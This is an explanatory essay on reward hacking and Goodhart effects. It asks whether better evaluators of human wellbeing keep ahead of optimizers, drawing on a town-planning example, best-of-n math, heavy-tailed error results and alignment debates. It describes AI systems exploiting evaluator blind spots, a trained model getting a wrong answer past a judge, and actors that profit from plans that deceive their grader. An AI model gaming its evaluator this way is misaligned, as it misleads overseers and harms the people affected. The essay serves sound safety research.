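# Whether more capable evaluators of human wellbeing stay ahead of the systems that optimize against them

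## Evaluators of wellbeing, optimizers and what staying ahead means

An AI system meant to improve human lives needs some way to tell better outcomes from worse ones. One option is a second system that scores outcomes by how good they are for the people concerned. For example, a town that has to redraw its map might use a planning system to propose where the homes, schools, clinics and parks should go. A second system, trained on surveys of how people in many towns rate their lives, predicts on a scale from 0 to 100 how well the residents would live under each plan. The planning system selects the plan with the highest prediction, and the town builds it.

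The system that scores the plans is the *evaluator*. The planning system is the *optimizer*, a search process or trained model that looks for whatever the evaluator scores highest. The number between 0 and 100 is the *proxy score*, and how well the residents' lives would actually go is the *true value*. The two differ wherever the evaluator makes a mistake. Suppose that in the surveys, people near a park and a clinic reported better lives, and no town had ever moved its whole population at once. A plan that demolishes every neighbourhood and rehouses everyone in towers beside a park and a clinic might then score 96, although it would cut most residents off from the friends and relatives they rely on. A bad plan that scores high is an *exploit*. *Optimization pressure* is how far the optimizer has moved from its ordinary proposals in search of a high score. Picking the best of a million drafts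 applies much more pressure than picking the best of three.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, commented in the Alignment Newsletter that machine-learning systems that encode proxies "must become more robust to optimizers". Larger and better-trained evaluators might achieve this, but the optimizers are improving too.

Planners of roughly this kind already exist. *Intelli-Planner* (Yong, Wang and Sun, 2026) trained one to assign land uses in communities in Beijing, Chicago and Madrid. One of the five parts of its reward was a satisfaction rating from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model that played residents, developers and government. In Beijing, the rating rose from 0.51 for the existing layout to 0.74 for the planner's. *LiPUP-MA* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2024) simulated residents' daily lives in the planned district, then had the simulated residents rate their satisfaction from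 1 to 5. Their average rating in a district of Berlin rose from 2.57 to 3.12 over three rounds of replanning. Both gains are in proxy scores. Ni and colleagues call their ratings simulation artifacts and leave calibration against real surveys to future work.

### How an optimizer applies pressure

The simplest method is *best-of-n selection*, which draws n plans, scores them all and keeps the top one. It can only return a plan that the planner would sometimes have proposed anyway, but it changes how often rare plans are selected.

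*Reinforcement learning* changes the planner itself. The planner, called the *policy* during training, proposes plans, the evaluator scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy slightly to make the kinds of plan that scored well more likely. This cycle then repeats; Yong and colleagues ran 5,000 training episodes for each community. Because the adjustments accumulate, a kind of plan that the original planner would almost never have produced can become routine. To limit this drift, designers often subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes for language models.

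The usual measure of that movement is *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities that the original and optimized planners give to the same plans and is expressed here in nats. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a simple example in which the optimized planner draws plans from the original until one falls into a chosen group, then returns that plan. If the group makes up one in a thousand of the original planner's plans, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. If it makes up one in a million, the divergence is about 13.8 nats. Each extra nat therefore means that the chosen plans are about 2.7 times as rare.

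Best-of-n moves up this scale slowly as the number of candidates grows. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves an upper bound under which even a million candidates give at most about 12.8 nats. In work from the GPT-3 period, on tasks such as summarizing text, OpenAI could typically push reinforcement learning to around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would have needed about 60,000 candidates per answer to reach 10 nats.

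KL divergence from the initial policy, measured in nats, is a fair measure of optimization pressure within one method but a poor one across methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning requires far more nats than best-of-n for the same gain in score. A policy can also drift in ways that don't affect the score, and a small, targeted shift can change its behaviour a great deal.

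### Why an accurate evaluator can choose a bad plan

*Average-case accuracy* is how often the evaluator is right about ordinary plans. *Robustness* is how accurate it remains on plans that an optimizer chose because they score well. An evaluator can be high in one and low in the other.

Suppose the evaluator correctly judges 99.9% of the plans that the planner ordinarily produces. Most of its mistakes are harmless, such as scoring a decent plan somewhat too low or too high. But one mistake in a hundred gives a terrible plan a score above 95, and no other plan scores above 90. Among a million candidates, the evaluator will misjudge about 1,000 plans, and about ten of those will be terrible plans with scores above 95. The plan with the highest score gets built, so it will be one of those ten, even though the evaluator judged about 999,000 plans correctly.

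Ordinary testing would probably miss the problem. A random sample of 1,000 plans contains about one mistake and has a 99% chance of containing none of the ten exploits. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the same mismatch in language model testing, where evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day.

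A better evaluator helps. The table gives the chance that the winning plan is an exploit, assuming the planner draws its candidates independently and severe mistakes remain 1% of all mistakes.

| Evaluator is right about | 1,000 candidates | 10,000 candidates | 100,000 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% of plans | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.99% of plans | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
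| 99.999% of plans | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Cutting an evaluator's mistakes tenfold protects it against a pool of candidates only ten times as large. If the optimizer can also search ten times as many candidates by then, it is as likely to find a mistake as it was before.

The argument depends heavily on the one-in-a-hundred figure, which isn't guaranteed. Training might remove the severe overratings first, in which case robustness would improve faster than accuracy, or it might remove them last. If every mistake were an underrating, the town would sometimes lose a good plan but would never build a terrible one because of a false score. We can't tell from the accuracy figure which of these is the case. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of some base policy. A proxy can meet this definition and still be badly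 wrong about behaviour that the base policy rarely shows, and an optimizer tends to move towards such behaviour.

Reinforcement learning also uses each score to steer the next proposals, whereas the table assumes draws that ignore earlier scores. A plan that the evaluator slightly overrates can therefore lead to plans that it overrates badly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that training pushes policies into an evaluator's blind spots because high scores take less computation to get there. The optimizer can exploit the evaluator's mistakes without detecting them, by keeping whatever scores well.

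### Three meanings of "staying ahead"

On the strictest definition, an evaluator stays ahead if the optimizer can't reach any exploit. This depends partly on how the optimizer searches, so the same evaluator can pass against one optimizer and fail against another. Yong and colleagues' Beijing community has 34 plots to plan and eight types of land use, which allows up to 8³⁴ (about 5 × 10³⁰) plans. Any learned evaluator almost certainly overrates some of them badly, but a search through a million plans will cover only a tiny fraction of the total. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes the behaviour a method could in principle produce from the behaviour a particular search finds, and notes that more samples can expose rarer errors in the scorer.

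Computer security usually works with a more modest standard, which allows exploits to exist as long as finding one takes more resources than the attacker has. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, applied this comparison to machine learning in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Most major operating systems almost certainly contain flaws that would let a stranger take full control remotely, but most attackers can't find them. FAR.AI judged at the time that machine-learning systems, by contrast, were often alarmingly easy to exploit. How hard an exploit is to find depends on the optimizer's computing power and on its access to information about the evaluator, which may be limited to the general approach, include the scores it returns, or extend to its full inner workings. The idea of a race fits this standard best, because the evaluator and the optimizer can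 both improve at different rates. If a better evaluator doubles the computation needed to find an exploit while the optimizer's computing power triples, the evaluator falls behind despite the improvement.

The town's residents might not care much about either standard. They would want to know whether their lives get better as the planner searches harder. On this third reading, the evaluator stays ahead as long as the true value keeps rising with the score, even if the planner finds exploits. An evaluator can make errors and still meet this standard. Wahi gives the example of one that adds the same constant to every score, so it is wrong about every plan but still ranks them all correctly. The evaluator fails under *overoptimization*, the stage at which the proxy score still climbs while the true value falls. A full guarantee against this would require what *Defining and Characterizing Reward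 Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls an "unhackable" proxy: one where raising the expected score can never lower the expected true value. The paper shows that this is a very strong condition. A town could reasonably settle for less. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* counts robustness as solved once nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. By that definition, robustness could be solved even if an attacker could permanently trick such systems into handing over 10% more in a trade.

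An evaluator can stay ahead in one of these senses and fail in another, and experiments seldom measure all three. Matches between Go programs show whether an exploit exists and how much computing it takes to find. Attacks on spam filters and other classifiers of different sizes show how much effort a successful attack takes as both sides use more resources. The true value of the results is measured mainly in experiments with *reward models*, which are evaluators trained on preference judgments, and in training runs against language models that act as judges. A Go program with a known losing line has failed the strictest test, but this doesn't imply that a planner that compares twenty drafts would make a town worse.

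### Accurate descriptions and stand-ins for wellbeing

All three readings here assume that the evaluator receives an accurate description of the outcome. In the town, the plan has to state that everyone will move house, and the builders have to follow it. A planner that left out the demolition, a bad traffic forecast, or tampering with the computer that stores the scores would defeat even a perfect judge of human lives. Setting these failures aside isolates the question of judgment, but it also makes the evaluator look more reliable than it would be in practice, where it would face them too. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that their planner's usefulness in real towns depends on how accurately the simulation models residents' lives.

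Even with perfect descriptions, catching an evaluator's mistakes requires knowing the true value, and nobody knows the true value of a town plan. The town builds one plan and never sees how life would have gone under the others. The effects take years to appear, and people disagree about what to count. According to the AI Safety Book's *Happiness*, a "general purpose wellbeing function" would have to settle how to weigh short-run pain, such as studying or exercise, against long-run happiness, how much the happiness of future people counts, and how much risk to accept. Researchers have trained evaluators that score the pleasantness of described situations, but most experiments on optimization pressure use tasks where the truth is easy to check.

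In Go, the rules determine who won, a spam filter can be checked against messages people have already labelled, and school mathematics has an answer key. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used such a key to catch exploits as they appeared. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model in training correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41. A judge model with nearly five times as many parameters, which was given the solution but not the key, accepted the answer. Where no key exists, researchers sometimes make one. Gao and colleagues needed more measurements than they could afford to have humans label, so they used a large reward model in place of humans and defined its score as the truth.

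Go is also a useful stand-in because one side's gain is the other's loss, so a Go program's main purpose is to withstand a hostile opponent. FAR.AI's researchers chose it because they expected this to make Go programs unusually hard to exploit. A weakness in one is therefore more telling than a weakness in a system whose designers had other priorities. Unlike human wellbeing, though, all of these stand-ins have an answer key. Anyone who adds 5, 8 and 28 can find Wang's exploit. If the survey data never covered a town that moved everyone at once, the evaluator's developers could retrain it many times on the same kind of data and still have no sign that the score of 96 was wrong.

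## Whether learning human values better makes the learned values safe to maximize

A more capable learner than the town's evaluator might have inferred from the same surveys that people rely on their neighbours, and given the towers a low score. Researchers have argued about whether better learning would reliably have this effect since the 2000s, starting with a proposal about recognizing happiness.

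### Hibbard's happiness recognizer

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire what these machines learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, with people's happiness as a reward and their unhappiness as a punishment. In this proposal, the recognizer is the evaluator and the more intelligent machine is the optimizer.

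Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected that such a machine would cover the galaxy in microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than any living person, and that tiny pictures of smiles would not fool it. He assumed that the evaluator would improve along with the optimizer.

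In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky (2008) responded that labelled examples don't determine where a category's boundary lies. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into smiles and everything else. Each labelled image halves the number of divisions that still fit, which makes almost no difference to a number that large. If the training set has three smiles as positive examples, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones, a category that includes molecular smiley faces fits it exactly as well as one that excludes them. What the machine learns therefore depends on its *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others.

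Yudkowsky added the premise that where people draw a boundary depends on values that the examples may never have involved. Pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece couldn't teach a machine whether it was murder to switch off life support for Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage, because nobody in ancient Greece was on life support. The last premise is that a powerful optimizer will reach such cases. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work, but once it is powerful it can manufacture them.

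He illustrated the danger with a story that he said might not be true. Researchers train a network on 100 photographs, half of them with camouflaged tanks, and it sorts another 100 perfectly. The Pentagon then finds that the network does no better than chance, because the tank photographs came from cloudy days and the rest from sunny ones.

The counting step is correct, but it applies equally to learners that work well. It would also "show" that no network could learn to recognize cats. Everything depends on whether the inductive bias of real learners happens to suit the category, and in 2008 Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about at least one case. His example of a naive hope was to train a neural network on winning and losing sequences of chess moves and expect it to play well. Eight years later the move-choosing network in DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had learned from human games and then from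 playing itself, won 85% of its games against the strongest open-source Go program without looking ahead at all. (Much stronger Go programs have since lost to opponents weaker than themselves, so the example doesn't settle the matter in Hibbard's favour either.)

Researchers could in principle test Hibbard's claim by building a series of increasingly accurate happiness recognizers and searching for the input that each one scores highest. Hibbard would be right that accuracy brings robustness if the top-scoring inputs looked more and more like happy people, and Yudkowsky would be right if they stayed as strange as before.

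Yudkowsky pointed out that a superintelligence could satisfy even a perfect recognizer of smiles by wiring human faces into permanent smiles. Learning to recognize smiles better can't correct this, because the mistake is in the choice of target. In 2004 Hibbard revised the proposal so that people's expressions of agreement would help define happiness. Yudkowsky objected that the machine could mass-produce imitations of people agreeing.

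### The argument from faces

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) responds to a related claim of Yudkowsky's, that human value is "fragile". If a machine's values leave out boredom, for instance, its ideal future might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replied that human faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, yet image models don't leave out noses. Grace showed eight pictures, taken without cherry-picking from a website of computer-generated faces, and all of them looked like ordinary people. A philosopher listing human values from memory may leave out boredom, as a child drawing a face may leave out the nose, but a system that learns from a lot of data makes a different kind of mistake.

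The argument also assumes that learned values would differ only slightly from human values, and that a slight difference would do little harm. Grace expects the difference to shrink with more data, unless training accidentally produces a system that has other goals and hides them. As for harm, people's values already differ from one another's, and Grace could not describe a slight difference that would be catastrophic. If all this is right, she says, systems trained to care about what a particular person cares about should be hard to tell apart from that person.

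Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, replied that he would be impressed when the image a model rated *most* face-like looked human. His reply started a long argument under Grace's essay over what the faces show. The website's pictures came from a *generative adversarial network*, which trains two networks against each other. A generator produces images, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real photographs. Visitors see samples from the generator, but a system that tries to bring about good outcomes needs something more like the discriminator, which judges whatever it receives.

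One of Grace's defenders set a generator's random inputs to zero, which gives the most probable point under the model, and got a normal face. Soares's side considered this the wrong test. Someone who wants to write an excellent essay is looking for the one that scores highest on quality, not the most probable one, so the judge of quality has to be reliable at that extreme. For a language model, the most probable text of a given length may be one word repeated over and over. One participant predicted that the image that the discriminator scored highest would look at least as odd as the pictures from DeepDream, a 2015 Google technique that altered photographs to excite an image classifier and filled them with eyes and dogs' heads. He hadn't run the experiment, and others said that somebody should, since people's guesses differed so much.

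He also predicted that if the discriminator stopped training while the generator continued, the generator would start to produce weird images that the discriminator accepts. The discriminator stays useful because it keeps learning from the generator's latest attempts. Many reinforcement learning systems have the same structure, with an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates how good they are. Once human labels run out, the critic can't learn from its new mistakes, but the actor can still find them. An evaluator of town plans would have this problem whenever the planner produced new plans faster than surveys produced new labels.

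Grace's defenders answered that nobody has to use a model this way. People get good pictures from image models because they sample from them instead of maximizing the discriminator's score. One defender mentioned planning systems built on *diffusion models*, which turn random noise into a plan step by step, while a second model steers towards high scores. Stronger steering produces plans that score higher but look less realistic, and a designer can turn it down. Critics objected that a system that samples from what people already do will not do much better than people.

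Both sides can be right. The faces are good evidence that modern learners don't drop whole components of a complicated concept, which was a serious worry in 2008, but they aren't evidence about maximization, because the website doesn't maximize anything. One of Grace's defenders agreed that robust classifiers are very hard to build and doubted only that alignment requires them. Faces also have more reliable labels than values, because people recognize faces almost perfectly but are much worse at recognizing a good future from a description. A model that learned their judgments of futures exactly would copy their errors, and more data wouldn't remove them.

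### Barnett's argument from language models

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) made the optimistic case based on how well models judge value. He distinguished understanding human values, which a system might do without telling anyone, from giving people a function they can consult about how good any outcome is, and both of these from getting a system to *care* about that function. He argued that MIRI's researchers had expected the function to be hard to specify, and that OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 already came close to providing it. GPT-4 usually gave sensible answers to ethical questions and told good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person. Barnett thought later versions would serve as an adequate "human value function", and offered to bet against anyone who disagreed.

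Barnett used one of Yudkowsky's own stories to argue that average human judgment is good enough. In it, someone wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and a genie grants the wish in a way that hurts her. In the story, the information missing from the wish is already in the wisher's brain, so a system with an ordinary person's judgment would have supplied it.

But Barnett also describes the task as specifying a function "that can be optimized safely", and his evidence doesn't show that models can do this. It consists of answers to questions that people thought to ask. These measure average-case accuracy, which has improved a good deal in language models since GPT-4. An ordinary person can rescue a mother from a fire and still fall for a fraud. Having a machine search a million plans for the one that person would rate highest would be a much harder test of their judgment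 than the genie's.

One commenter on Barnett's essay pointed out that Barnett and MIRI's writers meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant roughly what people say when asked. MIRI's writers often meant what people would want if they knew more and had thought for much longer, which Yudkowsky called *coherent extrapolated volition*. GPT-4's answers are evidence about what people say. Another commenter observed that the world already contains billions of beings with human-level moral judgment, and asked what a machine with the same judgment would add. It would add volume, since a model can rate an enormous number of new cases without thousands of hired raters. But having so many ratings also lets an optimizer apply a lot of pressure.

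Barnett's modest premise would be doubtful if models' ratings of everyday outcomes differed from people's by more than people differ among themselves. To test the claim about safe optimization, researchers would have to run a strong search with a model's ratings as its only target, then have people study the highest-rated results closely, with time and information that the model lacked.

A more general reason for optimism, given in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, is that evaluating something is usually easier than producing it. This is plausible for a sudoku or a mathematical proof written out in full, but less reassuring for a town plan, whose effects take years to show. An evaluator may also fail at an easy check, as when the judge in Wang's experiment accepted a wrong sum.

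### Whether better learners arrive at the same concepts

If capable learners all end up with the same concepts, Yudkowsky's count of possible categories matters much less. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested something like this in a comment under Yudkowsky's essay. Legg agreed that happy faces were too shallow a goal, but thought that the key to intelligence was perhaps the ability to form reliable, deep abstractions. On this view, a superintelligent machine would know the difference between a smiley face and a happy person. A later commenter added that a machine too stupid to tell the two apart would fail in many other ways long before it could fill a galaxy with anything.

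Yudkowsky replied that the natural concept might not be the one we want. A machine that needs to predict people would form a category of things that humans approve of, including things they approve of because someone has bribed or deceived them. A machine that only predicts behaviour does not need to learn what people would approve of if they knew the truth and had years to reflect, because that has no effect on how they behave now. The town's evaluator shows how a system could learn the wrong concept without anyone intending harm. It learned from surveys, and the pattern that best predicts survey answers is how people *rate* their lives. A planner could raise the ratings by lowering residents' expectations.

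Image classifiers offer some evidence on whether learners converge, and on what. An *adversarial example* is an input altered so slightly that people see nothing unusual, but the classifier gets it wrong. Zack Davis points out in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) that an adversarial example made for one network often fools others into the same wrong answer, so the networks must have something in common. To find out what, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures so that a network misclassified them, for example taking birds for bicycles and bicycles for birds, and labeled them with the network's wrong answers. A new network trained only on these pictures did well on unaltered ones. They conclude in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that the alterations flip features that are useful for classification. So the networks had converged on real patterns in the data that people don't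 use.

Size may change this. A commenter under Davis's essay complained that image networks rely too much on fine texture, whereas people go by overall shape. Another replied that this is not true of large models. ViT-22B, a very large vision model, decided by shape 87% of the time when shape and texture pointed to different answers, compared with about 96% for people. The first commenter suspected that designers had changed the architecture and training to match the human figure, in which case size alone might not explain the result. The reply was that people had predicted the effect of scale long before anyone could afford to test it. Even the commenter who was optimistic about scale expected adversarial examples to survive in larger models, though they would look less weird to us.

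The two also disagreed about inputs unlike the training data. The optimist thought that neither networks nor human vision generalize well to such inputs, and that people cope with unfamiliar cases by experimenting, reflecting and talking to one another. If so, a growing resemblance between networks and human vision on ordinary photographs is little evidence of how networks would judge the strange plans an optimizer would find. To test convergence properly, researchers would have to vary a model's size while keeping its design and data fixed, and compare its judgments with people's on deliberately strange inputs.

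### Whether training can iron out the squiggles

The title of Davis's essay comes from Yudkowsky's 2018 comment on the work of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Yudkowsky expected ordinary neural-network training to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever a network learns. He thought a powerful intelligence could find them, and he didn't think any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them. Christiano guessed that classifying every slightly altered image correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them correctly. He thought adversarial training would probably work with enough of both.

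A toy experiment that Davis describes shows that a network can have a squiggle despite near-perfect accuracy. Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, in a high-dimensional space. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 10 million new ones, yet it still assigned some points on each sphere to the other.

The explanation lies in the shape of the network's boundary, an ellipsoid made up of the points where α₁x₁² + α₂x₂² + … = 1, with one coefficient α for each axis. To classify every point correctly, each coefficient has to lie between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. Most of the network's coefficients were outside this range. A random point's length is spread over all the axes, so its classification depends roughly on the average coefficient, and the errors cancel. But an adversary can pick a point along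 a single axis whose coefficient is out of range. This network would have beaten the bottom row of the earlier table on accuracy, yet a search that used its scores could still have found its mistakes. A person shown the same data might have noticed that every point was at a distance of either 1 or 1.3 from the center.

Adversarial training attacks the problem by looking for mistakes during training. Aleksander Madry and colleagues wrote the goal as

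min over θ of the average of [ max over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and L the size of its error. For each image, an inner search finds the alteration δ, no larger than ε, that does the most damage. The outer search then adjusts the network to reduce that damage. On handwritten digits, the attacks that finally beat the trained network made changes a person would recognize, such as erasing part of the loop of a 9 to turn it into a 7 or a 4. Some other kinds of attack still worked.

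Guy Gaziv and colleagues went further with photographs. They trained networks to resist alterations of up to size 10, on a scale where two ordinary photographs differ by about 130, and then searched for alterations of up to size 30 that changed the networks' answers. People who saw the resulting pictures for up to 0.8 seconds changed their answers too, but random alterations of the same size had no effect on people's answers. Davis takes this as a clue that the squiggles can be removed after all, perhaps by using more computation.

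The result does count against the idea that neural networks are bound to represent the world in ways alien to people. But it is only partly reassuring for an evaluator of wellbeing, because the networks became more like people, and people turned out to be exploitable too. A commenter under the essay raised another difficulty, which is that adversarial training needs a rule for which changes the attacker may make and a correct answer for each changed input. With photographs, researchers assume that a picture of a bird still shows a bird after a tiny change to the pixels. No such rule exists for the state of a town. Closing one bridge is a small edit to a plan, but it might cut half the residents off from the hospital. An optimizer that can propose any plan also isn't limited to small edits.

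Christiano's prediction will look wrong if new attacks that people see through immediately keep working on large, adversarially trained networks. Yudkowsky's will look wrong if the only attacks that still work change what the input actually shows. Neither result would carry over from images to wellbeing without some way of getting the right answers about wellbeing.

### Turner's objection to maximizing a score

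Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks the search for a robust evaluator starts from a bad design. Suppose designers want an AI system to make diamonds. They train an actor to propose plans and a *grader* to predict how many diamonds each plan will yield. If the training succeeds completely, the actor aims for plans that the grader rates highly. A plan that fools the grader then serves that aim just as well as one that makes diamonds, and a better grader only makes deceptive plans harder to find. Turner compares a child who wants his mother to judge that he is working hard at school, and so gains by deceiving her, with a child who cares about working hard and gains nothing from deceiving her.

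Turner would rather build an agent like the second child. He argues that people make friends by meeting a few people and letting their feelings influence whom they see again, not by looking for the person who would most strongly trigger their sense of a promising friend. Values that work like this can be imperfect without disaster, because nothing is searching for the input that triggers them most strongly. An agent that understood itself might also foresee that searching all possible plans for the top score would turn up one of its own scoring errors, and decline to run the search.

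Critics replied that this moves the difficulty without reducing it. The designers would still have to give the agent the right values and notice if it had learned slightly different ones, which again requires good evaluation. Considering only two or three plans doesn't help if the process that suggests them already selects for the wrong thing. The agent also decides what counts as an error, so it might accept as original a plan that its designers would call an exploit.

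Turner answered by comparing the two designs at their best. An actor that truly wants high grades may never make a diamond, even if the grader was an honest attempt to measure diamonds, whereas an agent that truly wants diamonds makes them. That is a real advantage, but nobody knows how to reliably produce either agent, and comparing the best cases doesn't show which design is more likely to go wrong in practice. Experiments could help by letting a trained model discover a flaw in its evaluator and recording whether it uses, ignores or reports the flaw. Turner's case would be stronger if some training methods reliably produced models that left the flaw alone, even when they had reason to think nobody was checking.

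His objection also concerns what an agent wants once it is trained, but an evaluator can fail during training. If a town trains its planner by reinforcement learning, which reinforces whatever behavior scores well, it needs an evaluator that stays reliable throughout training, even if it hopes to end up with a planner that cares about the residents.

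## Mathematical limits on maximizing an imperfect score

How much searching an evaluator can withstand depends on how its errors are distributed as well as on their average size. Best-of-n selection is simple enough that this relationship can be calculated exactly.

### Errors that follow a bell curve

Write a plan's score as U = V + X, where V is its true value and X is the evaluator's error. Suppose V follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ_V, and X follows another with mean zero and standard deviation σ_X. Suppose also that the two are independent, so the evaluator is as likely to overrate a good plan as a bad one. A plan with score u then has an expected true value of

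μ + (u − μ) · σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)

A fixed share of any lead in score is real, and the rest is luck. The scores have a standard deviation of √(σ_V² + σ_X²), and the best of n draws lies on average m_n standard deviations above the mean, where m_n is about 1.54 for ten draws, 3.24 for a thousand and 4.86 for a million. The expected true value of the winning plan is therefore

μ + m_n · σ_V² / √(σ_V² + σ_X²)

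For large n, m_n is roughly √(2 ln n), which grows without limit, so the chosen plan's expected true value does too. If the average plan is worth 50 points and both standard deviations are 5, the best-scoring of ten plans scores 60.9 on average and is worth 55.4. The best-scoring of a million scores 84.4 and is worth 67.2. The evaluator overrates that plan by 17 points, but the town still gains from the search. Halving the evaluator's typical error would raise the plan's worth to 71.7. Under these assumptions, the chosen plan's expected true value always rises with the evaluator's accuracy and the number of plans searched.

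### Errors with heavy tails

Heavy-tailed errors change the result completely. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Financial returns are a familiar example.

A plan that scores 50 points above average, on a scale with no upper limit, might be 25 points better than average and overrated by 25, or it might be an average plan overrated by 50. With the bell curves above, each 25-point deviation has a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million, but the two together are still about ten billion times as likely as a single 50-point error. If quality keeps its bell curve but the chance of an error above x points is (5/x)³, almost every plan with such a score is an ordinary plan with a huge error. A 50-point error then occurs in one plan in a thousand, while a 25-point error on a plan that is also 25 points better than average occurs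 in about one in 436 million.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail than true value does, the expected true value of plans scoring above a threshold falls back to the average for all plans as the threshold rises. If the errors have light enough tails and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value of those plans grows without limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when further optimization is useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful. Independent heavy-tailed errors produce the weak form, in which the town ends up with a plan no better, on average,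 than one picked at random.

A more accurate evaluator only postpones this problem. If its errors shrink by half but their distribution keeps the same shape, errors of any given large size become one-eighth as common, and a search through eight times as many plans still finds one.

A penalty on KL divergence doesn't reliably help either. With the error distribution above, a policy could raise the chance of choosing plans overrated by more than 5,000 points from one in a billion to 1%. This would add at least 50 points to its average score, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15 nats. Choosing plans overrated by more than 500,000 points one time in 10,000 would add the same 50 points, with a divergence of about 0.002 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that under heavy tails, a policy can achieve any gain in score with an arbitrarily small divergence. Capping the score at 100 prevents this, but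 then every wildly overrated plan gets the same top score.

Real evaluators may not have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to score 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 strings written by a language model. Most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed, though the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. But if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, true value should never fall as optimization increases, and Gao and colleagues had seen it fall with their own reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors are not independent of true value.

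They give an example of how much this matters. Suppose an evaluator judges unusually good and unusually bad plans perfectly, but makes errors with twice the spread of the true values when it judges plans within one standard deviation of the average. The errors are light-tailed and average zero, yet the highest scores go to ordinary plans, and the true value of the winners levels off. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the independence assumption and conclude that with light tails, dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect. The example is a reason not to read this as a guarantee that true value keeps rising.

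### Rare blind spots

Heavy tails describe errors of every size, but an evaluator might instead be reliable almost everywhere and hopelessly wrong in a few places. If a fraction p of the planner's ordinary plans fall in such blind spots, the chance that n random draws include at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which reaches one half when n is about 0.693/p. This takes about 6,900 candidates at a rate of 1 in 10,000, and about 690,000 at 1 in a million. By Beirami and colleagues' upper bound, ln n − (n − 1)/n, these searches apply at most about 7.8 and 12.4 nats of optimization. Making the blind spots a hundred times rarer therefore adds about 4.6 nats to the optimization needed for an even chance of finding one.

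The table adds blind spots to the bell-curve example. It gives the average true value of the town's winning plan if every plan in a blind spot scores 100 but is worth nothing.

| Candidates | No blind spots | 1 plan in 10,000 | 1 plan in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55.4 | 55.4 | 55.4 |
| 100 | 58.9 | 58.3 | 58.9 |
| 1,000 | 61.5 | 55.6 | 61.4 |
| 10,000 | 63.6 | 23.4 | 63.0 |
| 100,000 | 65.5 | 0.0 | 59.3 |
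| 1,000,000 | 67.2 | 0.0 | 24.7 |

When the evaluator has blind spots, searching through more candidates helps up to a point and then does great harm. The better evaluator moves that point from around a hundred candidates to around ten thousand, but raises the peak by less than five points. A town that had tested its planner only up to the peak would have seen results improve with more search, and so would have had good reason to search harder.

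These figures assume random draws, but a search that learns from each score can need far fewer. Suppose an exploit requires 20 yes-or-no decisions to be set a particular way, which happens in about one random plan in a million. If each correct setting raises the score slightly, a planner can change one decision at a time, keep whatever scores higher, and reach the exploit after about 20 changes. Random drawing would need about 727,000 plans for an even chance of finding it. If the score stays flat until all 20 decisions are right, the scores give the planner no guidance and it does no better than chance. The danger therefore depends both on how rare an exploit is and on whether scores rise as plans get closer to it.

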